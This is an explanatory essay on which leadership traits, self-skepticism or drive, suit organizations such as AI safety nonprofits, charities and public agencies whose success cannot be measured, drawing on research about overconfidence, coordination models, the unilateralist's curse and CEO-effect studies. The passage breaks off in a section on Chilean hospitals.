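# What leadership traits suit organizations whose success cannot be measured

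## Which organizations cannot measure their success, and what is being asked of their leaders?

Some organizations cannot measure whether they are succeeding. Examples include a research group that works to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and many charities, policy institutes and public agencies. These organizations aim at illegible outcomes, which are results that nobody can observe, or credit to the organization, in time to guide its decisions. They still need directors, but most of the evidence about what makes a good director comes from settings where results are visible, for example in a business's accounts.

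Suppose the board of an organization that cannot measure its success has two finalists for the top job. One has built things quickly before, raises money easily and wants to double the staff within a year. The other spent much of the interview on ways the organization's plan could be wrong, including in the parts the board likes. At a software company, results would test either choice within a few years, but here no later figure will show whether the board chose well. If the organization grows, it may only be doing more of the wrong thing, and if it stays small and changes course twice, nobody will know whether the new courses were better.

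Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, illustrates the difference with the video-call company Zoom and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that runs conferences for people who want to do as much good as they can. Zoom can tell fairly easily whether it is on the right track. The Centre can count the new connections that people report after each conference, but some of those lead nowhere, some may do harm that no metric captures, and valuing the good ones requires assumptions about the next couple of decades, such as how dangerous AI will be. Garfinkel argues from this comparison that nonprofits should weigh self-doubt more heavily in hiring than startups do.

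The contrast is a matter of degree, because even firms have no single measure of success. As Ebrahim points out in *Measuring Social Change*, a company's shares can rise while it loses money. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993) observed in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that private organizations in a competitive market need not define success, because survival or failure will define it for them. A police department does not face this test. Wilson wrote that its budget tends to follow past funding and the state of public finances, with an occasional adjustment for worries about crime or misconduct. A charity's income depends on satisfying its donors, who are usually not the people it is trying to help.

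### Why the results stay hidden

Four things can make an outcome hard to measure, and many organizations face several at once. The simplest is delay. A think tank that helps shape a law this year may not learn until the 2040s whether the law did any good, and by then the director who chose the project will have left.

Success is harder to measure in prevention, because it means that a disaster does not happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster over the next ten years is 10% if a prevention program is useless and 5% if it works, and that the board initially thinks the program is as likely to work as to be useless. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 95% if the program works and 90% if it is useless. If no disaster happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, implies that the board's confidence in the program should rise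 from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. So even if the program had halved the risk, the board would have little more reason to believe in it than at the start. The board would learn more from a disaster, after which its confidence should fall to a third, but only once the harm had been done.

It is also hard to tell how much of a result is due to the organization. Wilson argued that the police are not necessarily at fault if a city's murder rate rises, and should not necessarily take the credit if it falls. Ebrahim traces the difficulty to a chain of causes that extends beyond the organization. Inside the organization, staff turn money and effort into goods or services, and managers can follow each step much as they would in a business. Outside it, whether those services change people's lives also depends on other influences. When a think tank's proposal becomes law, for example, allies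 and rivals will also have played a part, and a minister may have wanted the law anyway.

Finally, people may disagree about the goal. Ebrahim notes that funders, clients, regulators and staff often expect different things of the same nonprofit. One donor to an AI policy group may want development to slow down, while another wants it to continue with safeguards. They will disagree about whether a law that delays a new model by a year is a success, and neither waiting nor better data will resolve their disagreement.

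These organizations can still measure some things. Wilson thought the search for city-wide measures of police performance was doomed, and proposed measuring single neighborhoods instead. A resident would count the panhandlers and suspected drug dealers on the street at set times, the people who live there would answer a survey, and both would be repeated after the police had tried something. Ebrahim goes further and argues that many organizations should stop trying to measure distant outcomes and instead track what they can reasonably control or influence. A safety research group could likewise check whether engineers elsewhere use its methods, but a widely used method can still fail to make anything safer, so someone has to judge whether it does.

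### Wilson's four types of agency

How much is left to that judgment depends on the kind of work. Wilson sorted the tasks of government agencies by whether anyone can observe their outputs (the work staff do and what they produce) and their outcomes (the effects of that work on the world). Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the resulting grid to the tasks of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

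| Type | Work visible? | Results visible? | Example from Tavich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice to ministers |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people on benefits toward independence |
| Coping | No | No | Care and protection of children |

A single job or organization can fall into more than one cell. Paying benefits is production work, but the same job includes catching benefit fraud, which requires discretion that a manager cannot easily observe. Wilson warned readers to use the typology "with caution", and Tavich found that a single ministry had tasks in all four cells.

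An AI company also falls into more than one part of the grid. Selling access to its models is production work, which it can measure by revenue and customer numbers. Keeping those models from doing serious harm is procedural at best, because the company can count the tests it runs and the flaws it fixes, but not the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened. The same chief executive is responsible for both kinds of work, a problem public agencies have faced before. In a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, the policy consultant davekasten highlights its example of American workplace-safety inspectors, who concentrated on minor, clear-cut violations because these were easy to write up. They gave less attention to health hazards that mattered more but were hard to measure.

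A government AI institute that tests models and advises ministers is mostly procedural, because officials can read its reports. If the reports are secret, the public sees neither the work nor its effect. A policy think tank also publishes, but its private conversations with officials may matter more than its papers, and those conversations are coping work. The safety research nonprofit is the closest of the three to a coping organization. It produces papers, but much of a researcher's work is deciding which ideas to drop, and papers seldom record that.

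Little of this is craft work, where a director can leave the staff alone and judge them by the results. In a procedural organization, the director can check that people are doing the work but not whether it is worth doing. In a coping organization, it is hard to check even that the work is being done. So the choice of direction depends more on the leader's judgment than it does in a company with customers, and the two finalists would bring different habits to that choice.

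### Self-skepticism and drive

Self-skepticism is the habit of looking for reasons one's own plan may be wrong and changing course when the reasons are good. A person who lists objections but never acts on any of them does not have the trait. Drive is sustained energy, ambition and a bias toward action in pursuit of a goal, whether or not the goal is right.

A leader can be high in both energy and self-skepticism, or low in both, though people often talk as if more of one meant less of the other. A charity director might work seventy-hour weeks and open programs in three countries in two years, but also write down before each launch what would count as failure, and close the largest program when those signs appear. An official might go home at four and run the same program for fifteen years without ever wondering whether it works. Self-skepticism may even take energy. Wilson describes good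 executives as "soaking and poking", which means soaking up information and poking into corners to find out how things are really going, and says that among school principals this often requires "strong, even eccentric, personalities".

How often self-skepticism and drive occur together depends on their correlation. A correlation, written r, gives the strength of the association between two measures on a scale from -1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, so an r of 0.3 means 9%. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individuals from the average. On a bell-shaped scale, someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of people. If the two traits had a correlation of zero, one person in a hundred would be in the top tenth on both. With bell-shaped traits and an r of -0.3, that falls to about three in a thousand. The board's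 dilemma is therefore real even though the traits are separate, because there may well be no applicant who has plenty of both.

Nobody seems to have measured that correlation in the leaders of organizations like these. Researchers have measured traits related to the two, mostly by questionnaire. The closest to self-skepticism is intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes earlier work in which people who scored high on intellectual humility were more attuned to the strength of an argument. It also describes a related scale on which scores stayed stable over five months. Intellectual humility does not seem to be fully explained by broad personality traits. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, the open-mindedness part of the scale helped predict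 the extent to which people claimed knowledge they did not have, even after accounting for six such traits.

Grit is similar to drive. *Reliability and validity of simple Chinese version of grit scale*, following earlier work, defines it as passion and perseverance for long-term goals. Grit has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. The second part makes it only a loose match for drive, because a leader can pursue one purpose for thirty years while replacing the plan every five.

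There is little evidence on how these related traits go together. *Measuring qualities needed for interdisciplinary work* presents a questionnaire for researchers with separate items on admitting mistakes and on persisting when the work is arduous, and a person can agree strongly with both. But *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* found that willingness to revise one's views went with somewhat lower conscientiousness, the broad trait of being diligent and organized. If drive behaves like conscientiousness, there may be a mild trade-off between drive and willingness to revise one's views. That is a guess from questionnaires about everyday thinking, and candidates on a board's shortlist may differ.

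### Overconfidence, calibration and humility

Overconfidence is more than a lack of self-skepticism. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, uses the example of a ten-question quiz to separate three forms of it. A student who got three answers right but believes he got five has overestimated his score. A student who expects to have come top, when half the class did better, has overplaced himself. The third form, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and having them give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

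That last test is a test of calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely turn out to be true. Admitting ignorance is not enough to be well calibrated. Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people were aware of gaps in their knowledge but did not know how to allow for them in their estimates.

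One of the three forms can increase while another decreases. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by people's limited information, without assuming vanity. After a quiz, people have only a rough sense of how they did, so they guess a score between that sense and what they expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so their guess for others stays closer to what they expected. Someone who expected a score of five and got two might guess three for themselves and four for everyone else.

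In this model, the noisier the signal, the more weight the prior expectation gets, and when results cannot be measured at all, the estimate stays where it began. A director who took the job convinced that the plan would work could therefore remain convinced for a decade without being vain or careless. A researcher could not easily show that the director was overconfident, because there is no equivalent of a quiz's answer key to check that confidence against.

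Calibration partly solves this problem, because a director whose success at the mission cannot be measured can still make forecasts about smaller things whose outcomes will be known. It is uncertain how much those forecasts would reveal about the director's judgment on the mission. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was consistent across tasks. Overprecision might be consistent, depending on how the question is asked.

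Leadership researchers use "humility" to mean a more social quality, which includes admitting limits, crediting others and being teachable. In *Expressed Humility in Organizations*, Owens, Johnson and Mitchell (2013) developed a measure of it that uses observers' reports rather than self-reports. This avoids having to ask people how humble they are, but observers can only rate what they see. A director who thanks everyone warmly and never tests the plan may score well, while one who looks for flaws in the plan alone every evening but is short with colleagues the next morning probably will not.

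## Why might missing feedback call for more self-doubt, or for more conviction?

No market corrects a nonprofit whose results cannot be measured, so Garfinkel concludes that its leader has to question their own judgment. Several economists, however, have built models in which a leader with somewhat more conviction than the evidence justifies does better than one whose conviction matches the evidence. Both sides argue mostly from assumptions rather than data, so a board has to ask which assumptions fit an organization that cannot measure its results.

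### Garfinkel's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Energy and a bias toward action are worth little if the organization is heading in the wrong direction.
2. Customers and competitors correct a firm's direction, but nothing outside a nonprofit reliably corrects its direction.
3. The correction therefore has to come from inside, and above all from the leader, who has the power to change course.
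4. People who doubt themselves and think hard about decisions are better at this than people who are merely entrepreneurial.

If all this is right, advice from the startup world gives entrepreneurial traits too much weight for nonprofit hiring. Garfinkel has in mind the advice of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and of *Talent*, a book about spotting gifted people. The claim that self-doubters choose better directions most needs evidence, since a person can doubt a good plan as easily as a bad one, but Garfinkel mostly takes it for granted.

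Garfinkel's main example is the rocket company SpaceX. Elon Musk says he founded it largely to make human extinction less likely by getting people to other planets sooner. Garfinkel doubts that it does this, because Earth would have a much more habitable climate than Mars even after a nuclear war, and it is hard to think of a disaster in which a Martian colony would be more useful than bunkers on Earth. Some people argue that a Mars mission would also reduce other dangers by uniting humanity, but Garfinkel replies that the Apollo program had far from universal support in the United States and was driven in large part by rivalry with the Soviet Union.

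SpaceX had excellent feedback on its rockets, because each one either reached orbit or did not, but it had none on whether Mars was the right goal. If someone argued for building bunkers on Earth instead, Musk could reply that some disasters would reach those too, and the results of SpaceX's launches cannot show who is right.

Garfinkel gives weaker competition as another reason to think nonprofits can manage with less extreme drive. A startup often has to beat large, established firms despite having less money, less expertise and fewer connections. Its founder may need to work extraordinarily hard, take risks that the established firms avoid, and see an opportunity that everyone else has missed despite strong incentives to find it. Large nonprofits have much weaker incentives to look for opportunities, so they may leave good ones for a newcomer to find. If a bigger charity copies the newcomer's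 idea and does it better, that is a good outcome, even if it makes the newcomer redundant.

Garfinkel adds that this applies best to nonprofits with secure funding, and that drive remains important for all of them. Many nonprofits don't have secure funding. Their directors have to compete for the same donors to pay next year's salaries, and may need much of a startup founder's energy to do so.

One reader replied to Garfinkel that outsiders could set the mission and leave driven people to execute it. The example was "Super PPE", masks and suits good enough for an extreme pandemic, which would need to be designed and then made in huge numbers. Once a funder has decided that the world needs such equipment, engineers can test whether a mask works and accountants can calculate its cost, so the project's leader should be more entrepreneurial than self-skeptical. The reader thought Musk had defined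 SpaceX's mission badly and executed it superbly. Garfinkel agreed with these points.

The reply works when an organization chooses its direction once, at the start. A mask factory can run for years after one good decision. But every few weeks, staff in a safety research group choose which ideas to pursue, and an outside funder cannot make those choices for them. Whether a board or a deputy can make them instead depends on the organization's structure as much as on its leader's character.

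### A model of two leaders

Simple arithmetic shows how much of Garfinkel's conclusion depends on illegibility. Suppose a driven leader works at speed 2 and has a 50% chance of choosing the right direction, while a skeptic works at speed 1 and has a 70% chance. Work in the right direction produces 10 units of good for each unit of speed, so the driven leader produces 20 units when right and the skeptic produces 10. The expected result then depends on what happens when the direction is wrong.

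| If the direction is wrong | Driven leader | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody spots it early and stops, at a flat cost of 1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Nobody spots it, and the work achieves nothing | 10 | 7 |
| Nobody spots it, and the work does harm of 10 per unit of speed | 0 | 4 |

In the top row, for example, which is roughly the startup founder's position, the driven leader has a 50% chance of gaining 20 and a 50% chance of losing 1. That averages 9.5, and the driven leader wins comfortably.

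The driven leader is ahead by about as much in the middle row, where nobody ever discovers the mistake, so missing feedback alone does not favor the skeptic. If a wrong direction merely achieves nothing, a driven leader who is right half the time, and achieves twice as much when right, does better on average than a slower, more skeptical leader who is right 70% of the time.

Harm changes the result because a fast leader also does damage faster. If a wrong direction does *h* harm per unit of speed, the driven leader's expected result is 10 − *h* and the skeptic's is 7 − 0.3*h*. These are equal when *h* is about 4.3, so the skeptic is the better choice if going wrong does more than about 43% as much harm as going right does good.

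The skeptic could also win without any harm in the picture, if the gap in judgment were large enough. Since the driven leader is twice as fast, the skeptic has to be more than twice as likely to be right. If the skeptic is right 70% of the time and the driven leader 30%, the skeptic wins by 7 to 6. But if doubt does not improve judgment and both are right half the time, the skeptic wins only when *h* is above 10. Both leaders then do more harm than good on average, and the skeptic wins by doing less net harm.

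Wasted work also uses up money and people that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose each unit of speed takes resources that would have produced *c* units of good elsewhere, whether or not the leader's direction is right. The results become 10 − 2*c* for the driven leader and 7 − *c* for the skeptic, so the skeptic does better once *c* is above 3. This version fits the SpaceX example better, because Garfinkel's complaint there is that the talent and money could have done more for the stated mission.

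Garfinkel also suggests that some successful environmental groups may have harmed the environment on balance through their approach to nuclear energy. If so, more energetic leaders would have made things worse, and the groups' membership and income would not have shown it. To use the argument, then, a board needs to know not only that its results are hard to see, but also roughly how much harm its organization could do or what else its money could buy.

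### How conviction helps people work together

The two leaders in that model effectively work alone. Real directors need other people to commit to a plan, and some economists think conviction helps with this.

In *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012) model a leader who learns over time. The leader forms a first view of the situation and announces a plan. Staff, who each have some information of their own, decide what to work on. The leader then learns more and sets the final direction. The organization does worse if staff do not coordinate with each other, if their work does not match the final direction, or if that direction does not suit the circumstances.

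Staff know the leader may change course, so each guesses where the plan will end up, and their guesses differ because they have different information. A research director might ask fifteen people to spend two years learning a new method. If they expect the director to lose interest by the spring, several will keep a side project going, and the method will never get a fair test.

In this model, a resolute leader overestimates the accuracy of their first view. This overprecision makes the leader slower to change course than the evidence warrants, but staff can rely on the plan, so they commit to it. Bolton and colleagues cite Howard Stringer, who as head of Sony staked much of the company's strategy on the Blu-ray disc. Engineers, film studios and shops would all have preferred to wait and see whether the format succeeded, but it could succeed only if they all adopted it. The drawback of Stringer's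 firmness was the risk of tying the whole company to a losing technology.

In the basic model some excess confidence nearly always helps and a great deal always hurts. The best amount turns out to be modest. Statisticians call one divided by the variance of an estimate its precision, so an accurate estimate has high precision. The ideal leader's belief about the precision of the first view is

true precision of the first view + [*φ*(1 − *φ*)/2] × precision of the later information

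where *φ* is the precision of the leader's first view divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of one staff member's information. The part in square brackets is largest when the two are equally well informed, and even then it is only one eighth. If the later information is as good as theirs, the ideal leader overrates the first view by 12.5%. The figure rises if the organization cares more about coordination, but the basic result is a long way from a case for zealots.

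The formula also implies that overconfidence has little value in organizations without feedback, because the second term shrinks toward zero as the later information gets worse. A well-calibrated leader who learns nothing new has no reason to change the plan, and staff can count on that. In the model, conviction is most useful when continuing good and bad news might tempt the leader to switch plans, as in a company with customers.

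Real directors also change course for reasons other than evidence, such as a nervous donor or a clever argument over dinner. A director who reopened the strategy every month would leave staff working toward different goals, as in the model. This is a real risk with self-skeptical directors, but they can limit it by reviewing the strategy once a year and otherwise leaving it alone.

Bolton and colleagues then let the leader learn by watching what staff produce. Stubbornness does extra harm here, because staff who expect the leader to ignore them stop acting on what they know. Resoluteness helps only if the leader sees their work very clearly. When the leader and each member of staff start out equally well informed, the variance of the noise in what the leader sees has to be below about 1% of the variance of the leader's initial error. With more noise, a leader who gives their own initial judgment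 too little weight does better, because staff then have a reason to show what they know. With enough noise, a leader who fully trusts that initial judgment cannot learn from staff at all, and everyone follows the leader's announcement.

This matters most in what Wilson called coping organizations, because their directors see so little of the work. Under the model, the director of a safety research group therefore has more reason to be willing to revise the plan than the head of a testing institute does.

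### Vision, and who comes to work for it

Conviction also affects who joins an organization. Van den Steen (2001), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, imagines a firm where employees can develop one of two kinds of project and a manager decides which projects go ahead. Nobody yet knows which kind will succeed. The more strongly the manager believes in one kind, the more easily its supporters get approval, and so the harder they work. Employees who believe in the other kind lose motivation, but if they can choose between employers, many will go to a manager who agrees with them.

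A firm whose manager has a strong belief ends up with people who share that belief and work hard on it. Van den Steen defines vision as this kind of belief, and finds that under mild assumptions a board should choose a manager whose beliefs are stronger than its own. The advantage of choosing such a manager is greater when the firm depends on its employees' initiative, and it shrinks as the market becomes less uncertain.

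That last result probably gives only partial support for conviction in an organization whose results stay uncertain for decades. The employees in the model work hard because they expect a share of the revenue from successful projects, and everyone learns which projects succeed before the money is divided. A policy institute has no such revenue, but its staff may still work harder on ideas that the director likes, since most people want to see their work used.

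Sorting is riskier for an organization that cannot measure its success than for a firm. If a director's conviction drives away everyone who disagrees, the people best placed to notice a mistake have left. A firm can still learn of the mistake from falling sales. In an AI safety group, where the staff may have joined because they share the director's theory of how AI could go wrong, dissent from inside may be the only warning.

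Van den Steen also explains why vision tends to look more effective than it is. A manager with strong beliefs commits the firm to one bet, so both the best and the worst firms in a market will have visionary managers. People who study only the best firms will conclude that vision works, which is survivorship bias. Where success cannot be measured, nobody can tell the best organizations from the worst, and the visionaries people remember may be those whose organizations grew fastest or who spoke best.

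### Caring about the work when nobody can reward it

Another argument for strong feeling is that it can motivate effort. Employers of social workers, police officers and teachers have few measures of performance that they would want to tie to pay, so they depend heavily on what these employees care about. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2004) concludes that such employers should often hire biased people, who feel more sympathy or more hostility toward clients than the employer does.

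Whether staff should be sympathetic or suspicious depends on whether clients want accurate decisions. A patient wants heart surgery only if it is needed, so a doctor who cares about patients has a reason to diagnose carefully. A tax cheat benefits from a sloppy audit, so an inspector who sympathized with the cheat would have less reason to dig, and the tax office does better with someone suspicious. Medical tests are an intermediate case, because patients like to have them whether or not they are ill but value them more if they are. In such cases, sympathetic staff become more attractive as decisions get harder for the employer to check.

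This supports choosing a director who cares a great deal about the people or cause the organization serves, especially when nobody can check the work, but not one who is certain of the plan. The bias in Prendergast's model concerns the sympathies of front-line staff who handle individual cases. A charity director can care intensely about malaria and still doubt that the charity's bed nets are the best use of its money, and caring might even be why the director checks.

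The model also suggests that boards should be wary of advertising for passion. If the employer cannot observe applicants' sympathies, and these vary enough, the job attracts people from both extremes and puts off those in the middle. The extremes are people who want what the employer wants, but more strongly, and people who want the opposite and will risk dismissal to act on that. Both groups are highly motivated, and an organization that cannot measure success may take years to discover which kind of person it has hired.

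### Does AI safety have too few founders?

People in AI safety have had a version of this argument. Ryan Kidd, who helped build MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, argues that the field undervalues founders. Mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. Kidd wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, but at 25% a year it would grow only about sixfold. Kidd attributes the slow growth to a shortage of people who start and expand organizations, and acknowledges a conflict of interest as one of those people.

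Kidd thinks that the people most alert to catastrophic risks from AI tend to be skeptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, not the kind who charm investors and ship a first product quickly. Status and pay in the field also favor researchers, and funders have sometimes held back young organizations for fear of overly fast growth. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year.

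Garfinkel and Kidd agree that few people have both sets of traits. But Garfinkel asks what the head of an organization should be like, while Kidd asks what the field is short of. If nearly everyone in a field doubts and few people build, another builder may be worth more than another doubter, even if doubt is the more important trait. Kidd's growth figures do not show whether this is true of the field, because they measure only its size.

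A commenter named Cleo replied that AI safety founders should be averse to risk. Investors like founders who take wild bets because investors can lose only what they put in. Someone who puts $1 million into each of twenty startups can lose at most $20 million, and if one of them returns $100 million, that easily covers the other nineteen failures. Cleo argued that in AI safety the possible losses are as unlimited as the possible gains, so a funder cannot expect to come out ahead just by backing many bold, unrelated projects.

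Kidd answered that most AI safety startups would find it hard to do much harm, because so many people and so much money are already pushing AI forward that one more small group makes little difference. Kidd named exceptions, such as founding another company that builds frontier models or an advocacy group that turns people against AI safety.

In the model above, Kidd and Cleo disagree about the size of *h*. Kidd could be right about most ventures and still be wrong overall, because a few bad cases can raise the average. If 19 out of 20 wrong directions do no harm and the other does harm of 100 per unit of speed, the average is 5, which is above the break-even point of 4.3. But Kidd's exceptions are fairly easy to recognize in advance, so a funder could take more chances on the founder of a training program and look much harder for self-skepticism in someone who wants to train a large model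 or run a public campaign.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse gives leaders a reason for self-doubt even if their judgment is as good as anyone's. It arises when any one of several people, acting alone, could do something that affects everybody.

Suppose five research groups have each discovered the same technique, which could make AI systems safer but would also help people misuse them. Publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group means well and has only a 20% chance of misjudging this. If each acts on its own judgment and their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one publishes. For *N* such groups, each with a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

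Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, stress that nobody in such a case has to be selfish or biased. Even when errors of optimism and pessimism are balanced, the most optimistic group decides. They compare this to an auction won by the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

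Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious each party should be. In their example, the true values of possible projects follow a bell curve around zero, and each party's estimate has an error as large as the typical spread of those values. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. If two parties could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four parties the threshold rises to 1. The right amount of caution depends partly on how many others could do the same thing. A board can find that out more easily than it can judge a candidate's character.

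Caution sometimes means letting a project go ahead. When any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A director with a veto over a joint safety agreement should therefore be suspicious of his or her own objections. Someone whose doubts always lead to "no" would block even more good projects.

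A leader doesn't need a doubting temperament to deal with the unilateralist's curse. The groups could share what they know, or vote and abide by the result. In a simulation with five parties, Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. But the most confident leader is also the most tempted to ignore the vote.

As *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, because much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent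 action so strongly that the curse did some good by offsetting that pressure. Kidd complains that AI safety discourages founders in a similar way. To the extent that this is true, ordinary projects call for less extra caution.

The calculation also assumes that each party ignores what the others have done. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers agents who learn from each other's actions. If four capable groups have had the same technique for a year and none has published it, a fifth group should suspect that they had a reason not to. But other people's inaction is weaker evidence in a field where few are looking for opportunities, as Garfinkel says of nonprofits. A director who finds a promising project that nobody has tried should ask the people who could have tried it whether they turned it down or never thought of it.

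## How much difference does the person in charge make?

The board's choice between its two finalists matters only if organizations do better under some leaders than under others. The leader effect is the share of the differences in organizations' performance that is due to who is in charge. Researchers have estimated it for companies, hospitals, government offices and sports teams, all of which have some yearly measure of performance. Estimates for companies range from almost none to about a third of the differences in profitability, mostly because researchers disagree about how to separate leadership from luck.

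### Dividing up a company's results

Researchers usually estimate a leader's effect with variance decomposition, which divides the variation in many firms' yearly results among its possible sources. The result measured is typically return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the firm owns). A statistical model first gives each calendar year its own average, then each industry, then each firm, and records how much of the variance each step explains. It then gives each chief executive a separate average, and the additional variance this explains is the leader effect. A 2007 study by Crossland and Hambrick attributed 3.6% of the variance to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the firm and 13.4% to the chief executive, which left about half unexplained. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that most estimates of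 the leader effect are near 15%.

These figures describe differences between leaders, not the value of having one. If all chief executives were equally good, the leader effect would be zero, even if every firm would collapse without one.

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza showed that this method produces an apparent leader effect even when there is none. Fitza replaced the firms' real results with random numbers but kept the rest of the data, including who ran which firm and when. Chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3% of the variance, compared with 17.7% in the real data. Fitza concluded that leaders had an effect distinguishable from chance on only about 4 to 5% of the variance.

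The false effect arises because a chief executive who serves four years gets the average of four random numbers, which rarely equals the firm's long-run average, and the model counts the gap as the executive's effect. The size of the error depends on how many averages the model fits. Quigley and Graffin rebuilt the dataset with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives, so fitting an average for each executive took 2,228 more averages than fitting one for each firm. Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives about 11%, which is the leader effect they found in random numbers. Their figure is lower than Fitza's because they left out executives who served only one year.

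Quigley and Graffin accept that the error exists but argue that Fitza subtracted too much. Real profits depend partly on the year, the industry and the firm, so they contain less noise than random numbers for the model to attribute to executives. A standard correction, which penalizes a model for each average it adds, reduces the leader effect from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much executives vary within firms, and firms within industries, instead of fitting a separate average to each. It gave a leader effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

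Neither correction deals with luck that lasts as long as the leader does. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall over faulty ignitions when she became head of General Motors. Such luck inflates the leader effect, unless good leaders tend to have bad luck. Similarly, if a teacher added a random number of points to every exam, some good students would fall toward the average and some weak ones would rise, but the scores as a whole would be more spread out. It is therefore doubtful that, as Quigley and Graffin suggest, lasting luck hides as many real differences as it creates and so cancels out over many executives.

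Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the leader effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method researchers use. The trade publication Carrier Management (2015) reported that Fitza thought the average chief executive's four-year tenure might be too short for luck to even out.

Other researchers have found still larger effects. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) argued that broad industry and firm averages reveal too little about the conditions each executive faced, and developed a method that describes those conditions more closely. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied it to 33,996 yearly results, about seven times as many as the original study, and attributed about a third of the variance to chief executives. The share was smaller where executives had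 served longer, as one would expect if luck inflates the figures for short tenures, though there may be other reasons.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested for leader effects by shuffling the order in which leaders had served, while keeping each leader's years together and the results in their real order. They then checked whether the real order of leaders fit the results better than many shuffled orders did. This accounts for trends and lucky streaks, which remain in the shuffled data. In large American cities, for example, mayors seem to explain 60.8% of the variance in employment, but mayors in a random order explain 60.6%.

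For nearly 600 large American companies, the real order fit significantly better on only one of nine outcomes, the firm's cash holdings. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. The same test found clear effects for coaches in football, basketball, baseball and hockey, so it can detect leaders who matter. But Berry and Fowler's simulations show that it often misses an effect of 5% and becomes reliable in most settings at about 15%. Their result is hard to reconcile with an effect of a third, but compatible with Fitza's 4 to 5%. They also note that firms may choose their executives so well that little difference is left to find.

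### Hospitals in England

Following leaders from one organization to another is a better way to separate their effect from that of their circumstances. Unusually good results at one organization may be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation if the same leader also gets good results at the next.

Janke, Propper and Sadun (*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, 2019) used this method on English public hospitals between 2000 and 2013. Of 469 chief executives, 95 had run two hospitals for at least two years each. They predicted each hospital's results from its own long-run average, national trends, and features such as its patients' ages, then tested whether executives who beat the prediction at their first hospital also beat it at their second. A score of 1 would mean that the whole advantage carried over, and 0 that none did.

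The score was −0.04 for clinical results such as deaths and infections, −0.05 for finances and −0.07 for staff satisfaction. It was 0.20 for a group of measures that included admissions and waiting times, but this was weak evidence of a leader effect and may partly reflect trends that began before the executive arrived. Pay carried over more clearly, with a score of 0.28. Hospital boards evidently thought some executives were better and paid them more, but those executives did not get noticeably better results.

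Janke and colleagues also assigned the executives to hospitals at random and ran the standard test for leader effects 100 times. The effects were significant every time, so a significant result on this test alone is not good evidence that leaders make a difference.

The researchers found little evidence that good executives had been sent to failing hospitals, which could have hidden their ability. Short tenures may be part of the explanation, since the median was three years. Hospitals whose executives stayed longer had somewhat better finances and happier staff, though executives may also stay longer where things are going well. The study also found hints that some executives suit particular hospitals, as those with a clinical background had better clinical results at teaching hospitals. The researchers also suggest that executives may have spent their effort on political targets, or that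 a large hospital has too much inertia for one person to change it quickly.

### Hospitals in Chile

The evidence from Chile's public hospitals is very different. A reform that Congress passed in 2003 replaced an opaque, discretionary way of appointing senior public managers with open competition, and raised their pay. Hospitals adopted the system at different times, so *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet. In the three years after adoption, the share of patients who died in hospital fell by about 8% from its earlier level of 2.6%, which is about two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

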